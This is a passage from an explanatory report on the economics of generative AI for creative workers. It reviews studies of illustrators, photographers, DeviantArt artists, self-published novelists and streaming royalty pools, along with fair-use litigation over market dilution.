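Illustrators also made small changes to the tags they used and the franchises they drew from. Among the 15 percent whose usual tags attracted the most AI posts, heavily affected tags had made up about a fifth of all the tags they used, and this share dropped by about 2 percentage points after the launch. Tags describe a picture and help viewers find it, so these illustrators may have changed what they drew, or they may have drawn the same things and labelled them differently to avoid the AI posts. Those in the franchises with the most AI posts also began to draw from more franchises, by about 0.06 a month per person, or one extra franchise a month for every 17 illustrators.

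An illustrator who spreads her work across several franchises is less likely to find all of them flooded with AI pictures. But fans often follow an illustrator for one set of characters, so she may lose some of her followers by branching out. The study doesn't measure whether illustrators who moved to other franchises did better than those who stayed.

### Why one study finds gains and the other losses

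The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Zhang and colleagues added up all the character art orders on Mihuashi, regardless of artist or method. Kim and colleagues focused on people who were not posting AI work. In the 100-creator example, the first study estimates *g*, the growth in total spending, and the second comes closer to measuring how a non-adopter fares. Non-adopters can lose while the market grows, as they did on the stock image site.

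The markets also differ in how much they can grow. Lower prices bring new money into commissions, because a person who would never have paid $100 for a drawing may pay $40. Pixiv was free to view before and after the launch, so generators couldn't make the pictures cheaper to look at, and viewers had limited time. The same illustrator could have gained in one market and lost in the other, by taking more commissions at lower prices while fewer people noticed her posts.

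Cheap AI commissions did appear on Japanese sites, but the sites shut them out. Skeb, a commission platform, announced in December 2022 that it would ban illustrations made even partly with AI (Morrissy, 2022). Pixiv's similar service, Requests, first separated requests for AI-made work from ordinary ones, then decided in May 2023 to stop allowing AI requests. Pixiv (2023) described sellers who used AI only to fill requests much faster, and buyers who sent the same request to several of them and cancelled the rest once one accepted. These buyers treated AI sellers as interchangeable, which suggests that competition would soon have driven the price down towards the value of a few minutes' work.

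These bans protected non-adopters on the sites that imposed them. Because of the bans, the Chinese results may not apply to Japan, where adopters had fewer places to sell.

Neither study reports anyone's income, but some later Japanese surveys do. The Freelance League of Japan surveyed 24,991 creative workers, 54 percent of them illustrators and 15 percent manga artists, according to Automaton's *89% of Japanese artists consider generative AI “a serious threat”*. About 12 percent had lost income to generative AI in the past year, including 2.7 percent who had lost more than half, as The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* reports. In a smaller survey in spring 2026 by the newspaper Nikkei and a freelancers' association, 22 percent of about 300 visual creators said that AI had reduced their income, mainly because companies placed fewer orders, according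 to Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact*.

Respondents to the League's survey judged for themselves whether AI had caused their losses, and people who have lost work may be more eager to answer. The survey is still informative because nearly 89 percent of respondents considered AI a threat, while only about an eighth as many reported having lost work to it by the start of 2026.

The Nikkei result fits less well with the Chinese study, in which commercial orders were growing and hardly getting cheaper. One survey in another country can't overturn that finding. But Zhang and colleagues thought commercial buyers stayed with artists because the pictures generated in 2022 weren't good enough. If they were right, that protection was temporary, because generated pictures have improved enormously since then. Some clients now demand AI tools along with lower fees and shorter deadlines, according to The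 Decoder.

### Comics since 2022

Much the same is true of comics. Kim and colleagues used comic artists as the comparison group because the generator couldn't keep a character consistent, but current image models have largely overcome this limitation. They can redraw a character from a picture in a new pose or scene, and OpenAI's models can edit part of a picture on request. NovelAI no longer relies on Stable Diffusion and now offers models it built from scratch, according to its guide to *Image Generation*.

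So comics are almost certainly more exposed to AI than they were in 2022, but how much more is unknown, because the Pixiv study ends in March 2023 and no later study in this literature repeats it for comics. In that study, AI comics got fewer bookmarks a month than handmade ones, 39 against 45, even though the AI comics were all recent, which favored them because posts get most of their bookmarks early. Inconsistent characters may have been part of the reason. If so, today's AI comics would do better.

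Comics are harder to replace than illustrations because a comic needs a story, dialogue and a sequence of panels that a reader can follow. Someone who has read 30 chapters also wants the next one from the same author. An illustration takes a few seconds to enjoy, and the next one in the list can easily replace it. A generator that draws consistent characters can do much of the drawing for a comic but less of the planning. Writers who can't draw may therefore gain the most, while artists paid to draw other people's stories may lose the most.

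The effect of newer generators on illustrators will also be harder to measure, because comic artists, whom earlier tools barely affected, can no longer serve as a comparison group.

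## Creators whose work became training data: Unsplash and DeviantArt

Creators whose work trains AI tools, such as the illustrators whose drawings went into NovelAI's generator, can stop supplying the material that improves those tools, an option Alabama's corn farmers did not have. Researchers have studied how photographers and artists reacted when sites offered their work to AI developers, or seemed to.

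### Why one contributor has little to bargain with

Suppose 50,000 illustrators each supplied 100 pictures to a generator, its users gain $10 million a year, and this gain is proportional to the square root of the amount of training data. If one illustrator withdraws her pictures, users lose about $100 a year. A developer has no reason to pay her more than that for her consent, and a contract with her could easily cost more to draw up. If all 50,000 withdrew together, users would lose the whole $10 million a year, or $200 per illustrator.

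Her position gets worse as additional data matters less. If the gain grows with the amount of data to the power of 0.1, her pictures are worth only $20 to the developer, although the tool still couldn't exist without the group.

Refusing does little for her either. Suppose the generator costs each illustrator $400 a year in lost commissions, and this loss shrinks in proportion to the tool's value. In the square-root case, her withdrawal saves all illustrators together about $200 a year, but her own share is less than half a cent. Adopters still benefit from the tool, whether or not they contributed pictures to it.

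Luo and colleagues model a creative marketplace and assume that a platform which doesn't pay for training data requires creators who sell there to let it train on their work. They explain that creators who could opt out would have no incentive to share, because sharing improves the AI without raising sales of their own work. A creator who leaves the platform takes her data with her but earns nothing there.

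Bigger sellers do better in real negotiations. According to ProMarket's *Content Licensing Agreements Will Concentrate Markets Without Standardized Access* (2025), creators whose work is hard to track or license are often left out entirely, although some collecting societies have begun to license their members' works collectively.

Artists with a recognisable style have a stronger reason than others to withhold their work. Lin (2024) points out in *Hiding From Generative AI* that a generator trained on enough of one artist's work can imitate that artist. The imitation depends heavily on the artist's own pictures.

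### Lost demand and deliberate withdrawal

A creator may post less because fewer people want her work, as probably happened on Pixiv, where illustrations lost bookmarks. She may also hold work back on purpose, either to keep it from AI developers or to protest against a site that offered it to them. The difference matters for policy because a promise not to train on her pictures might persuade her to post again if she withheld them on purpose, but it wouldn't bring back lost customers.

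Researchers can look for different signs of each motive:

| Why she posts less | Attention per work | Her posts on other sites |
|---|---|---|
| Viewers or buyers have switched to AI works | Falls | Fall wherever AI works compete with hers |
| She is keeping work from AI developers | Little change | Fall wherever developers could collect her work |
| She is protesting against one site | Little change | Little change |

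These signs are imperfect, because one person can have all three motives, and a site may be too valuable to her to leave.

### Photographers on Unsplash

Unsplash is a stock image site with about 6 million free photos and illustrations. In the summer of 2020 it released 25,000 of them as a dataset for commercial AI use. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) compares photographers whose work was in the dataset with those whose work was not. The two groups had behaved similarly before the release.

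The timing helps to rule out lost demand as the reason for a fall in uploads. The public had no image generator like Stable Diffusion until 2022, so AI-made pictures can't explain a fall in the first two years. After that, competition from these pictures should have affected both groups.

In the May 2025 version of the study, photographers whose images were in the dataset uploaded about 40 percent fewer images a month than the comparison group, and they were more likely to leave the site. Professionals reacted more strongly than amateurs, and so did people with several images in the dataset. *How AI could discourage the creativity it depends on*, from Esade, the business school where one of the researchers works, adds that the decline grew after August 2022, when Stable Diffusion became widely available.

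Many of the photographers also posted on Instagram, and their activity there did not change significantly, so they had not moved their uploads to it. This also suggests they hadn't lost interest in photography or run out of time, since either would have reduced their Instagram posts too.

The photographers in the dataset were also three times more likely to join Unsplash+, a paid service that bars the use of its images for AI training. They seem to have been protecting their work, but they may also have wanted to be paid, because the release had shown them that companies valued their pictures. Some of the missing free uploads may have gone to the paid service instead. The study doesn't measure income, and a photographer who gave away fewer pictures and sold more could have ended up better off.

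Esade notes that nobody asked the photographers for their reasons. Another possible explanation is that Unsplash happened to choose pictures from people who were unusually productive at the time and would have slowed down anyway. This is less likely because the two groups behaved similarly beforehand.

The new images on the site also became less varied and less novel. In the 2024 version, according to Lin's summary, the affected photographers began uploading pictures more like existing ones, judging by their keywords. The 2025 version attributes the loss of novelty to who stayed on the site rather than to a change in anyone's habits. This explanation is more worrying for AI developers because it means the people who withdrew had been supplying the more unusual pictures. But the total effect was small. Esade gives estimates of about 4 percent less variety and 2.5 percent more repetition over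 three years.

### If Unsplash had released everything

Peukert and colleagues also estimate what would have happened if Unsplash had opened its whole catalogue to AI developers, assuming that everyone on the site would have reacted as the affected photographers did. They write in their introduction that the supply of new images would fall by half, but their detailed calculation gives 39 percent. The 39 percent figure is better because it comes from the calculation itself and is close to the measured fall in uploads.

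The true figure could be smaller, because a photographer may resent having her pictures singled out more than she would resent a rule that applied to everyone. Photographers also reacted to a public release, whereas developers often collect works without telling anyone, and creators can't react to a use they don't know about. Cooper, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *The Law and Economics of Generative AI and Copyright*, describe limited transparency about where training data comes from.

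The reaction could also be larger. Photographers with more images in the dataset cut back their uploads more, and opening the catalogue would include every image by every photographer. The comparison group may have uploaded less for fear that its images would be included next, which would hide part of the reaction. And some people may have decided not to join Unsplash.

The extrapolation therefore gives good reason to expect a large fall, but the 39 percent figure is little more than a guess at its size. The figure is also for photographs supplied to one free site, not for all the photographs people take.

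### Digital artists on DeviantArt

DeviantArt is one of the oldest and largest sites for showing art, with over 75 million registered members in 2023. Artists sell downloads, commissions and subscriptions there, and games and animation companies use it to find people to hire, so artists who post less can lose income.

On 11 November 2022 DeviantArt launched DreamUp, an image generator that produced three pictures in a minute for less than 10 cents a request. Lin studied what happened to 4,947 artists who did not use AI. Of these, 4,388 were digital artists, who paint on a computer or tablet, and 559 made physical objects such as jewellery, dolls and woodwork. Lin used the craft artists as the comparison group because DreamUp could easily produce pictures like the digital artists' work but could not make physical objects. DeviantArt's staff had featured all of the artists in a daily selection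 before 2021, so the study offers little evidence about beginners.

After the launch, digital artists posted 21 percent less than they would have if their output had changed in line with the craft artists'. Artists posted nothing in about 70 percent of the monthly observations, so Lin prefers Poisson regression, which suits counts with many zeros. An ordinary linear regression gives a smaller fall.

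| How Lin treats unusual artists | Poisson regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|
| Includes everyone unchanged | −21% | −12% |
| Caps the highest monthly counts | −14% | −10% |
| Drops the 1% with the most erratic output | −19% | −17% |

The 12 percent estimate could be due to chance. Taken together, the estimates suggest a fall of between a tenth and a fifth.

Craft artists posted slightly more after the launch, perhaps because DreamUp gave them ideas or because they were competing harder for attention. If so, the comparison exaggerates the digital artists' decline. But Lin collected the data about ten months after the launch, so artists who had already deleted their accounts were missing from it. If more of them were digital artists, the actual decline was larger than the data show.

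Some artists may have started uploading less before DreamUp. *At the edge of a generative cultural precipice* (2024), a small descriptive study of artists on DeviantArt and the portfolio site ArtStation, found that senior artists appeared to upload less and junior artists more. It attributes the senior artists' decline partly to the boom in NFTs, tradable certificates of ownership for digital files, which had already made artists worry about theft. The study did not test this statistically.

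### Did the artists lose viewers?

Lin found no clear change in views or downloads per work, and concludes that competition for attention is unlikely to explain the fall in posts. The evidence for this is limited, because the estimated 2 percent rise in views has a margin of error that runs from a fall of about a quarter to a rise of more than a third. Linear regressions also show that favourites fell by 22 percent and comments by 13 percent. Lin attributes these falls to a few hugely popular works, which could mean that the most successful artists lost some of their audience.

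The price of paid high-resolution downloads did not change detectably, and just 252 artists sold them. This is the only evidence on money, and Lin doesn't report anyone's income.

Lin also followed 1,467 of the artists who had professional accounts on Instagram. Their posts fell by about 24 percent on DeviantArt and 6 percent on Instagram, and the Instagram fall could be due to chance. This supports the idea that the artists withdrew from DeviantArt and otherwise kept working as before. But only 170 of these artists were in the craft group. The margin of error allows for a fall of up to 18 percent on Instagram, so the difference between the two sites may be smaller than it appears.

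Lin found no sign that artists began keeping their more popular pictures off DeviantArt after the launch, though the paper's title suggests that they were hiding their work from AI. Artists who feared imitation would presumably hold back their best or most distinctive pictures. Lin compared pictures that artists posted on both DeviantArt and Instagram with those they posted only on Instagram. The pictures on both sites got more likes on Instagram, so artists had been choosing better work for DeviantArt, and this gap did not change after the launch. Artists with more popular work also did not cut back more than others.

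Artists who were hiding would also have had reason to worry about Instagram, where anyone can look at a professional account. The pattern therefore looks at least as much like a protest against DeviantArt as self-protection. Some artists may have feared both sites equally but decided they needed to keep their Instagram followers.

### Adopters on DeviantArt

About 11 percent of the artists in Lin's sample used AI, judging by the tags and descriptions on their work. The AI users who were already on the site before the launch posted 55 to 60 percent more afterwards, more than twice the 25 percent gain that Zhou and Lee estimated on another art site. Linear models give lower estimates of 37 to 39 percent, which could be due to chance.

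Before DreamUp, the adopters already posted about 5.3 works a month, compared with 1.4 for digital artists who did not adopt. Lin matched adopters with craft artists by country, gender and age, but not by ambition or free time, so some adopters might have increased their output without AI.

The 4,388 digital artists who didn't use AI had together posted an average of about 6,300 works a month, so a 21 percent fall removes about 1,300. The 539 adopters had posted about 2,800, so a 55 percent rise adds about 1,600. The total barely changed, but the adopters' share rose from about 31 to 47 percent.

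This leaves out newcomers, some of whom posted far more. Artists who joined in August 2023 averaged about 1,500 works a month in their first three months. Their works each got fewer downloads than those of established artists, but viewers still had to scroll past them.

### Why the launch and the training default cannot be separated

When DreamUp launched, DeviantArt treated every work on the site as available to outside AI datasets unless the artist objected. According to Plagiarism Today's *Lessons from DeviantArt's AI Debacle*, artists had to opt out one work at a time or submit a form for human review, which reportedly took up to ten days. Artists were furious, and the company reversed the default. Fortune (2022) reported that it did so the same day, while Lin says it took two days.

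The company announced the new default in *UPDATE All Deviations Are Opted Out of AI Datasets*. Under this default, each page carries a "noai" flag, which is only a request that developers not use the work.

Lin writes that works on DeviantArt entered DreamUp's training data by default. DeviantArt disputes this in *Create AI-Generated Art Fairly with DreamUp*, which says that DreamUp relies on outside technology such as Stable Diffusion, whose makers trained it on the open web. The company also promises not to add members' images to those training sets. If that is true, DreamUp itself took nothing new from the artists. But Stable Diffusion may already have learned from their pictures, and flagging the pictures could not undo that.

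Artists therefore learned on the same day that the site was offering a cheap competitor to their work and that the company had been willing to let AI developers use that work without asking. Both pieces of news concerned digital artists much more than jewellers, so a comparison of the two groups measures the combined reaction, and the same data can't be used to separate the reaction to each. Lin (2025) still framed the question as one about copyright concerns in later slides.

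Other events affected the same artists at about the same time. Midjourney, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion had all opened to wider use in the previous four months, and in January 2023 artists sued DeviantArt and two AI companies. Lin's estimate averages over the 14 months from November 2022 to December 2023, but the original default lasted at most a couple of days. If the default caused most of the fall, it must have destroyed trust that the reversal did not restore.

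To separate the two causes, researchers would need to study a site that released its members' work without launching a generator, as Unsplash did in 2020, or one that launched a generator without using its members' work.

The Chinese site Lofter came close to the second case. It opened an image generator on 6 March 2023, said it had not trained the tool on users' works, and took it offline two days later after protests. Huang, Fu and Ghose studied the aftermath in a 2023 paper, since published as *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior*. According to Lin, the 2023 version found that artists posted 40 to 50 percent fewer works, and that the drop continued after the tool was removed. A generator that was available for two days can't have drawn many viewers away from artists. In the published version, popular artists, artists who also used other sites and artists who disliked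 AI cut back the most. Their posts expressed fears of being replaced, complaints about the quality of AI art and concerns about copyright. Huang, Fu and Ghose conclude that artists were reacting to the launch as a sign of the site's commitment to human creators. Some may also have doubted the company's claim about its training data.

### Fewer human works, poorer tools?

Withdrawal could eventually hurt the adopters too, because generators learn from human works. Lin cites a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Shumailov and colleagues, who found that models degrade when developers repeatedly train them on the output of earlier models. The DeviantArt figures show how this could begin. After the launch, the featured artists posted about as many new pictures as before, but nearly half came from people who used AI.

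Gans (2024) argues in *Will User-Contributed AI Training Data Eat Its Own Tail?* that such a decline is unlikely. In his model, people contribute to a shared resource because they care about its quality, but each is tempted to leave the work to others. An AI trained on their contributions can supply similar ones, which gives people more incentive to make the contributions that take more effort, and overall quality rises.

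This seems to describe volunteers on a question-and-answer site well, since they could leave the routine questions to the AI and concentrate on the hard ones. It fits illustrators less well, because they need commissions, and the AI may take the ones they relied on for income. The Unsplash photographers, who gave their pictures away, are closer to Gans's volunteers. They still cut back their contributions, which suggests that his argument also depends on contributors not resenting the use of their work.

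There is little direct evidence on how much developers still depend on new human works, and most of it concerns text. The research group Epoch AI estimates that, if trends continue, training datasets will reach the size of all available public human text between 2026 and 2032. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, reports that this could happen by 2027 if developers train smaller models on more text to make them cheaper to run. But the Epoch researchers expect developers to make better use of the data they have, generate artificial data and use data from fields where it is plentiful.

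OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* rejects the idea that AI has used up its supply of data, an idea it attributes to Elon Musk and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. It argues that AI's relationship with data is becoming more dynamic and more private. OpenMined develops privacy technology, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

Developers' spending suggests that some human works are still worth paying for. ProMarket described AI companies signing licences with major publishers in late 2025. The companies may be paying partly for protection from lawsuits, though, so the deals don't prove that their models would be worse without the material.

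The drop in posting by artists on DeviantArt and Lofter has had little effect on image generators so far, since the generators kept improving. Developers keep their archives, so they will probably need new human works mainly for things that did not exist when the archives were built, such as this year's clothes, products and news events.

In the meantime, other artists are the people most likely to miss the withheld works. Lin points out that artists learn by looking at one another's work, and when an artist withholds a picture from DeviantArt to keep it from an image generator, students there can't study it either.

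## Self-published fiction on Amazon

AI developers have also trained models on novels, but self-published novelists who withhold new books to keep them out of training data lose the income from them. These novelists usually sell on Amazon, which has about two-thirds of the global ebook market, according to Reimers and Waldfogel. Amazon requires authors to declare AI-generated text but doesn't tell readers, so readers who want books by human authors have to guess which ones are. In 2023 it limited each author to three new books a day, which still allows more than a thousand a year.

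*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* follows 14,419 self-published ebooks released between January 2023 and March 2026, in genres such as romance, fantasy and crime. The researchers picked the books at random after excluding those that had hardly sold. They obtained the full texts by emailing authors, borrowing from libraries and buying copies. One of the five biggest publishers gave them daily sales data up to June 2026.

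### Three bands of AI text

The researchers ran every chapter through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a passage. A book's score is the share of its passages that Pangram did not label as human-written. Books that score zero have *no AI text*, those above zero and up to 25 percent have *light* AI text, and the rest have *substantial* AI text.

In tests on more than 566,000 texts, Pangram wrongly flagged 0.04 percent of human texts and missed 0.14 percent of AI texts. One falsely flagged passage is enough to put a novel in the light band. If each novel had 200 passages and Pangram's errors were independent, a 0.04 percent false-flag rate would put about 8 percent of entirely human novels in that band. In this sample, that would be roughly 750 books, nearly a third of the band.

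Random errors are very unlikely to make Pangram flag more than 25 percent of a human-written novel as AI text, although it might consistently misclassify the work of an author with an unusual style. Comparisons between books with substantial AI text and books with none are therefore much more reliable than any finding about the light band.

Pangram also analyzes only the text, so a book can score zero even if its author used AI to plan the plot or design the cover. The books with no AI text can therefore include some by adopters.

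### What books with AI text earned

These figures cover each book's pre-orders and its first 90 days on sale:

| Band | Share of books | Share of sales | Share of revenue | Share of the best-selling 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI text | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 73% |
| Light AI text | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% | 17% |
| Substantial AI text | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 10% |

On average, a book with substantial AI text earned about half as much as a book with none. The 25 percent cutoff for "substantial" makes little difference to this result. With a 10 percent cutoff, books with substantial AI text made up 24.9 percent of the books and earned 15.2 percent of the revenue. With a 50 percent cutoff, they made up 15.0 percent of the books and earned 7.1 percent of the revenue, so the books with the most AI text did worst.

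Books with substantial AI text had almost no sales in early 2023 but accounted for about 20 percent of the sample's sales by the second quarter of 2026. The researchers also built a weekly top 25 for each genre. The share of places held by books with light or substantial AI text rose from almost zero to about 40 percent, and by the end of the period 31 percent of the books entering the lists had substantial AI text.

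The top 25 rankings cover only the books in the researchers' sample, so they are not Amazon's bestseller lists. The reported growth implies that the sample held about 376 books from the first quarter of 2023. Science fiction, the smallest genre, would have had about a dozen, so any of them could make the top 25. A place in the 2026 rankings means more because a book had to beat far more competitors.

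### Adopters who kept publishing

The researchers followed 824 author names for up to a year after each one's first book with substantial AI text. More than half, 439, released no further book of that kind in that time. Of the 385 that did, 287 published more books per month than before.

This doesn't show the effect of AI on a typical author, because the 385 are by definition people who kept publishing. Some names also first appear in the data with an AI book, so their earlier rate is zero and any later book counts as an increase. Only 24 of the other 439 names published more than before.

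A minority of author names account for much of the output and the money. The most productive quarter of the 385 names released about 60 percent of the group's later AI books. The highest-earning name brought in $1.7 million from eight titles within a year, and the highest-earning book made $643,000 from about 80,000 copies, or about $8 each. These dollar amounts are what readers paid, and authors received less because Amazon takes a commission. Many writers use several pen names, so the true concentration is probably greater.

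Other adopters rely on volume. According to press reports cited in the study, a romance writer known as Coral Hart released more than 200 novels under 21 pen names in one year and sold about 50,000 copies, or roughly 250 per novel.

### What books without AI text lost

In the study's sample, the number of books selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold between early 2023 and early 2026 while revenue grew only 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling book fell by about 54 percent. Part of this fall comes from how the researchers built the sample, which contains no books from before 2023.

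A hypothetical market shows why. Authors release 100 books every quarter, and each book earns $1,000 in its first quarter and $100 in every later one. In the first quarter, the sample has 100 books earning $100,000. By the 13th quarter, the end of the study period, it has 1,300 books earning $220,000 a quarter. The number of books has grown 13-fold, revenue has grown 2.2-fold and revenue per book has dropped from $1,000 to $169, even though authors release books at the same rate and new books earn as much as the first ones did.

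The study avoids this problem by comparing books at the same age. It compares revenue from pre-orders and the first 90 days for books released in 2023 and 2025, counting only books that sold at least one copy. Among books with no AI text, revenue per book fell in seven of the eight genres. It rose 35 percent in the eighth, which combines fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror.

Books with no AI text earned less than before, so average earnings did not fall only because AI books earned little. Readers or their money must have gone elsewhere. The researchers believe they went to AI books, and point out that AI reached fantasy later and less than any other genre.

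That is plausible, but the comparison can't prove it. Revenue per book rose in 2024 in all three bands, even though AI books were already spreading. Fantasy is only one genre, and it could have become more popular for unrelated reasons. Books released in 2025 also competed with two more years of older ebooks, many of them written by people, because ebooks never go out of print. The researchers describe their evidence as observational.

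The fall in revenue per book among authors with no AI text seems unlikely to come from the most successful authors switching to AI. Reimers and Waldfogel found that less successful authors were more likely to use AI, and losing those authors should have raised the group's average.

Books with no AI text held fewer of the top 25 places in genres where AI books made up more of the releases, down from about 88 percent to 63 percent. Some of this drop is automatic, because a group with a smaller share of the books tends to hold fewer places even if its books are as popular as before. An author who loses a top 25 place still loses visibility, but the figure is weak evidence of how much income is lost with it.

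### Kindle Unlimited as a shared pool

Members of Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's book subscription service, pay a monthly fee to borrow as many of its books as they like. Amazon pays authors from a common fund according to how many pages members read, so when one author's books are read more, less is left for the others, much as in music streaming.

Books with no AI text outsold books with substantial AI text, both in genres where many books are in Kindle Unlimited and in genres where fewer are. Where Kindle Unlimited was common, the lead was 8.5 percentage points smaller in share of sales and 8.4 points smaller in share of revenue.

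Kindle Unlimited subscribers pay nothing extra to try an unknown author, which may help AI books find readers. Someone who has to pay $8 for a novel has more reason to choose a familiar name. Subscribers also tend to read a lot within a genre, which suits producers who can release a new book every week.

The evidence that Kindle Unlimited has a special effect is weak. There are only eight genres, and the researchers dropped the middle ones, leaving a handful on each side of the comparison. Their data also do not separate borrowed books from purchases. They describe the result as a difference between genres and do not claim that Kindle Unlimited caused it.

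### How much readers gained

Reimers and Waldfogel studied ebooks of all kinds in 30 Amazon categories. Monthly releases rose from about 100,000 in 2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. Growth was fastest in travel, where the busiest month of 2025 had nine times as many new books as the busiest month of 2022. Romance releases grew about threefold, and general literature and fiction releases grew by only about a third.

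They ran Pangram on 1,000-word previews of 48,193 books and counted a book as AI unless the entire preview was classified as human. By that measure, more than half of new books in 2025 were AI, compared with the 20 percent that had substantial AI text in the fiction sample. Their data also include nonfiction and the many books that nobody buys.

Books with AI text received about 61 percent fewer reader ratings than other books from the same category and month. Much of this gap reflects differences between authors who use AI and those who don't. More than 40 percent of the books by authors who started after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10 percent of the books by authors who had published before. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, 2025 books with AI text got about 29 percent fewer ratings than books without it.

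This gives another rough value for *m*, the multiplier on an adopter's weighted output. An adopter who triples her output and loses 29 percent of her readers per book has an *m* of about 2.1. In the 100-creator example with 20 adopters, each non-adopter would earn $82 and each adopter $174. An author may use AI for books she cares less about, though, so the tool may not account for the whole 29 percent drop.

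Readers' gains grew as AI books became more common and better liked. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate the rise in consumer surplus at 0.4 percent in 2023, 3.3 percent in 2024 and 7 percent in 2025. Even the 2025 gain is small compared with the tripling of releases, because most AI books have very few readers. In categories where releases grew faster, the 200 most popular new books each month were no better liked than in other categories, but lower-ranked books were.

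In the first version of the paper, from January 2026, Reimers and Waldfogel projected a long-run gain of a quarter to a half. They had not yet used an AI detector to separate the two kinds of book.

### Why the two studies disagree about human authors

Reimers and Waldfogel found that human-written books attracted about as many readers in 2025 as before, which seems to conflict with the falling revenue in the fiction study. Established authors released more books after 2023 and kept up their output of books without AI text.

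Both studies could be right. One covers every kind of ebook and counts ratings, while the other covers self-published fiction and measures revenue, which also depends on prices. Reimers and Waldfogel also average the logarithm of ratings, so a typical book counts as much as a bestseller, whereas average revenue depends heavily on bestsellers.

Suppose nine novels earn $100 each and a tenth earns $10,000. If the bestseller's revenue drops to $7,000, average revenue falls by 28 percent, but the average based on logarithms falls by less than 4 percent. If AI books mainly took sales from the most successful human authors, the loss would show up only in the fiction study. The rising number of AI books in that study's top 25 lists fits this explanation.

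The rating counts for recent books are also less certain, because Reimers and Waldfogel had to project how many ratings each book would have after six years, in some cases from four months of data.

Neither study follows individual authors' incomes. A novelist who earns 20 percent less per book can keep the same income by publishing 25 percent more books, which would appear as rising productivity in one study and falling revenue per book in the other. Unless AI did the extra work, she would also be working more for the same income.

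### Market dilution in court

American courts weigh four factors in fair use cases, including the effect on the market for the copied work. Under the *market dilution* argument, training an AI model on books can harm their authors even if the model never reproduces a sentence, because the model can produce huge numbers of competing books.

In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), a group of authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. The U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the ruling lists three kinds of harm that Judge Vince Chhabria considered. He found that Llama did not output a meaningful amount of the authors' text, and he held that authors have no right to control a market for licensing books as training data, if one exists. He took more seriously the third harm, market dilution, in which AI-generated works compete with the originals, and thought it would affect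 some types of work more than others. But the authors had given him no real evidence of dilution, and Meta won.

The ruling for Meta left others free to argue that competition from books that don't copy anyone's text is a harm that copyright law recognises, as Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) explains. Judge William Alsup had rejected that argument two days earlier in a case against Anthropic, according to the law firm Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs*.

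No appeals court has settled the disagreement through the Meta case. The authors asked for an early appeal on a different question, whether copying pirated books for training can be fair use. Law360's *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) reports that Chhabria refused in July 2026. Williams writes in *AI Litigation Tracker* that Chhabria wants the issues to reach the appeals court as a "tidy package" with related cases.

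The dilution argument is now before Judge Sidney Stein in New York, who is hearing the combined lawsuits by authors, newspapers and publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft. In September 2026 the parties asked him to rule on fair use without a trial, and in November he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). At least 44 of them discuss dilution (Kang, 2026, *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*). Stein had not ruled when Kang wrote on 20 November.

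Publishers and unions argue that AI companies copied authors' books to build a competing product. One union brief quotes an early OpenAI employee who predicted that genre fiction authors would worry about AI replacing them on Amazon. The opposing briefs call this ordinary competition. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, points out that Julia Quinn, who wrote the *Bridgerton* novels, has no right to keep other romance novels off the market. The law professor Matthew Sag adds that copyright gives rights to individuals and is poorly suited to harm spread across a whole profession (*Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, 2026). OpenAI has quoted 20 briefs in its defence, including one from the US government (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

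The disagreement is partly about what copyright is for. Large numbers of cheap substitutes matter if its purpose is to keep people writing, even when none of them copies a sentence, but not if it only protects each author's own words. The research gives both sides some support, because human authors seem to be earning less per book but have not yet written fewer books.

The fiction study addresses questions that Chhabria said the evidence should answer, such as whether AI books compete with human ones and how this affects sales. It also looked for traces of older books, using phrases of five or more words that appear in at most five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a huge sample of the web. Such phrases covered 45 percent of the text in the 50 top-earning books with substantial AI text, 38 percent in the 50 top-earning books with none, and 19 percent in prize-winning and prize-nominated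 fiction. The AI bestsellers therefore contain more existing phrases, but human genre fiction also contains more of them than prize-level fiction does, and the measure can't show that an AI copied any particular book.

A defendant would also point out gaps in the study. It doesn't identify which company's model wrote the AI books, though this matters less for OpenAI than for Meta, because Reimers and Waldfogel cite a survey in which 85 percent of the authors who used AI used ChatGPT. A bigger problem is that the evidence of falling revenue comes from self-published genre fiction, whose authors are much easier to replace than some of those in the OpenAI case. The proposed group there includes George R. R. Martin and Jodi Picoult, whose readers look for them by name.

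## Music streaming and the shared royalty pool

Music streaming services pay for music from a shared fund, much as Kindle Unlimited does for books, but they count plays instead of pages. Subscribers pay the same monthly fee however much they listen, so an extra play usually brings in no extra money. AI tracks now make up between a third and a half of the new music that some services receive, and musicians' groups say these tracks are draining the fund. The loss looks small so far, because people seldom play AI tracks and the services refuse to pay for many of those plays.

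### Pro-rata and user-centric payment

Spotify, Apple Music and several other services use *pro-rata* payment, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms*. The service puts part of its revenue into a pool, and an artist with 1 percent of all streams gets 1 percent of the pool. Under *user-centric* payment, the service divides each subscriber's fee among the artists that subscriber played.

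Imagine a service with two subscribers, Mara and Joe, who each pay $10 a month, of which $7 goes to musicians. Mara plays one singer 900 times a month, and Joe plays a folk duo 100 times. Then Mara also starts playing 400 AI-generated study tracks a month, but still plays the singer 900 times.

| Monthly income | Singer | Folk duo | AI tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-rata, before | $12.60 | $1.40 | – |
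| Pro-rata, after | $9.00 | $1.00 | $4.00 |
| User-centric, before | $7.00 | $7.00 | – |
| User-centric, after | $4.85 | $7.00 | $2.15 |

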